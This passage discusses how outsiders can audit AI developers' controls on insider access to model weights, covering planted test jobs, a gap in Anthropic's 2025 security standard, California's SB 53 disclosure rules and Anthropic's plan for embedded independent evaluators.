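An employee with access to the logs can do all of this. An outsider depends on what the company chooses to show, so the outsider should pick which identities to test and watch the planted jobs run. The audit standard also matters. Anthropic's 2025 security standard did not cover insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights, so a company could meet it without restricting the code those insiders run.

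The law gives outsiders only limited help. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks that assess catastrophic risk. Carlucci and colleagues could not tell from public documents who carries out those assessments or who is responsible for access policies. They treat both as information a developer should disclose.

Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support such access, including how to fund the evaluators and protect their independence. Evaluators with that access could plant the test jobs and compare the logs themselves, without relying on the company's summary.
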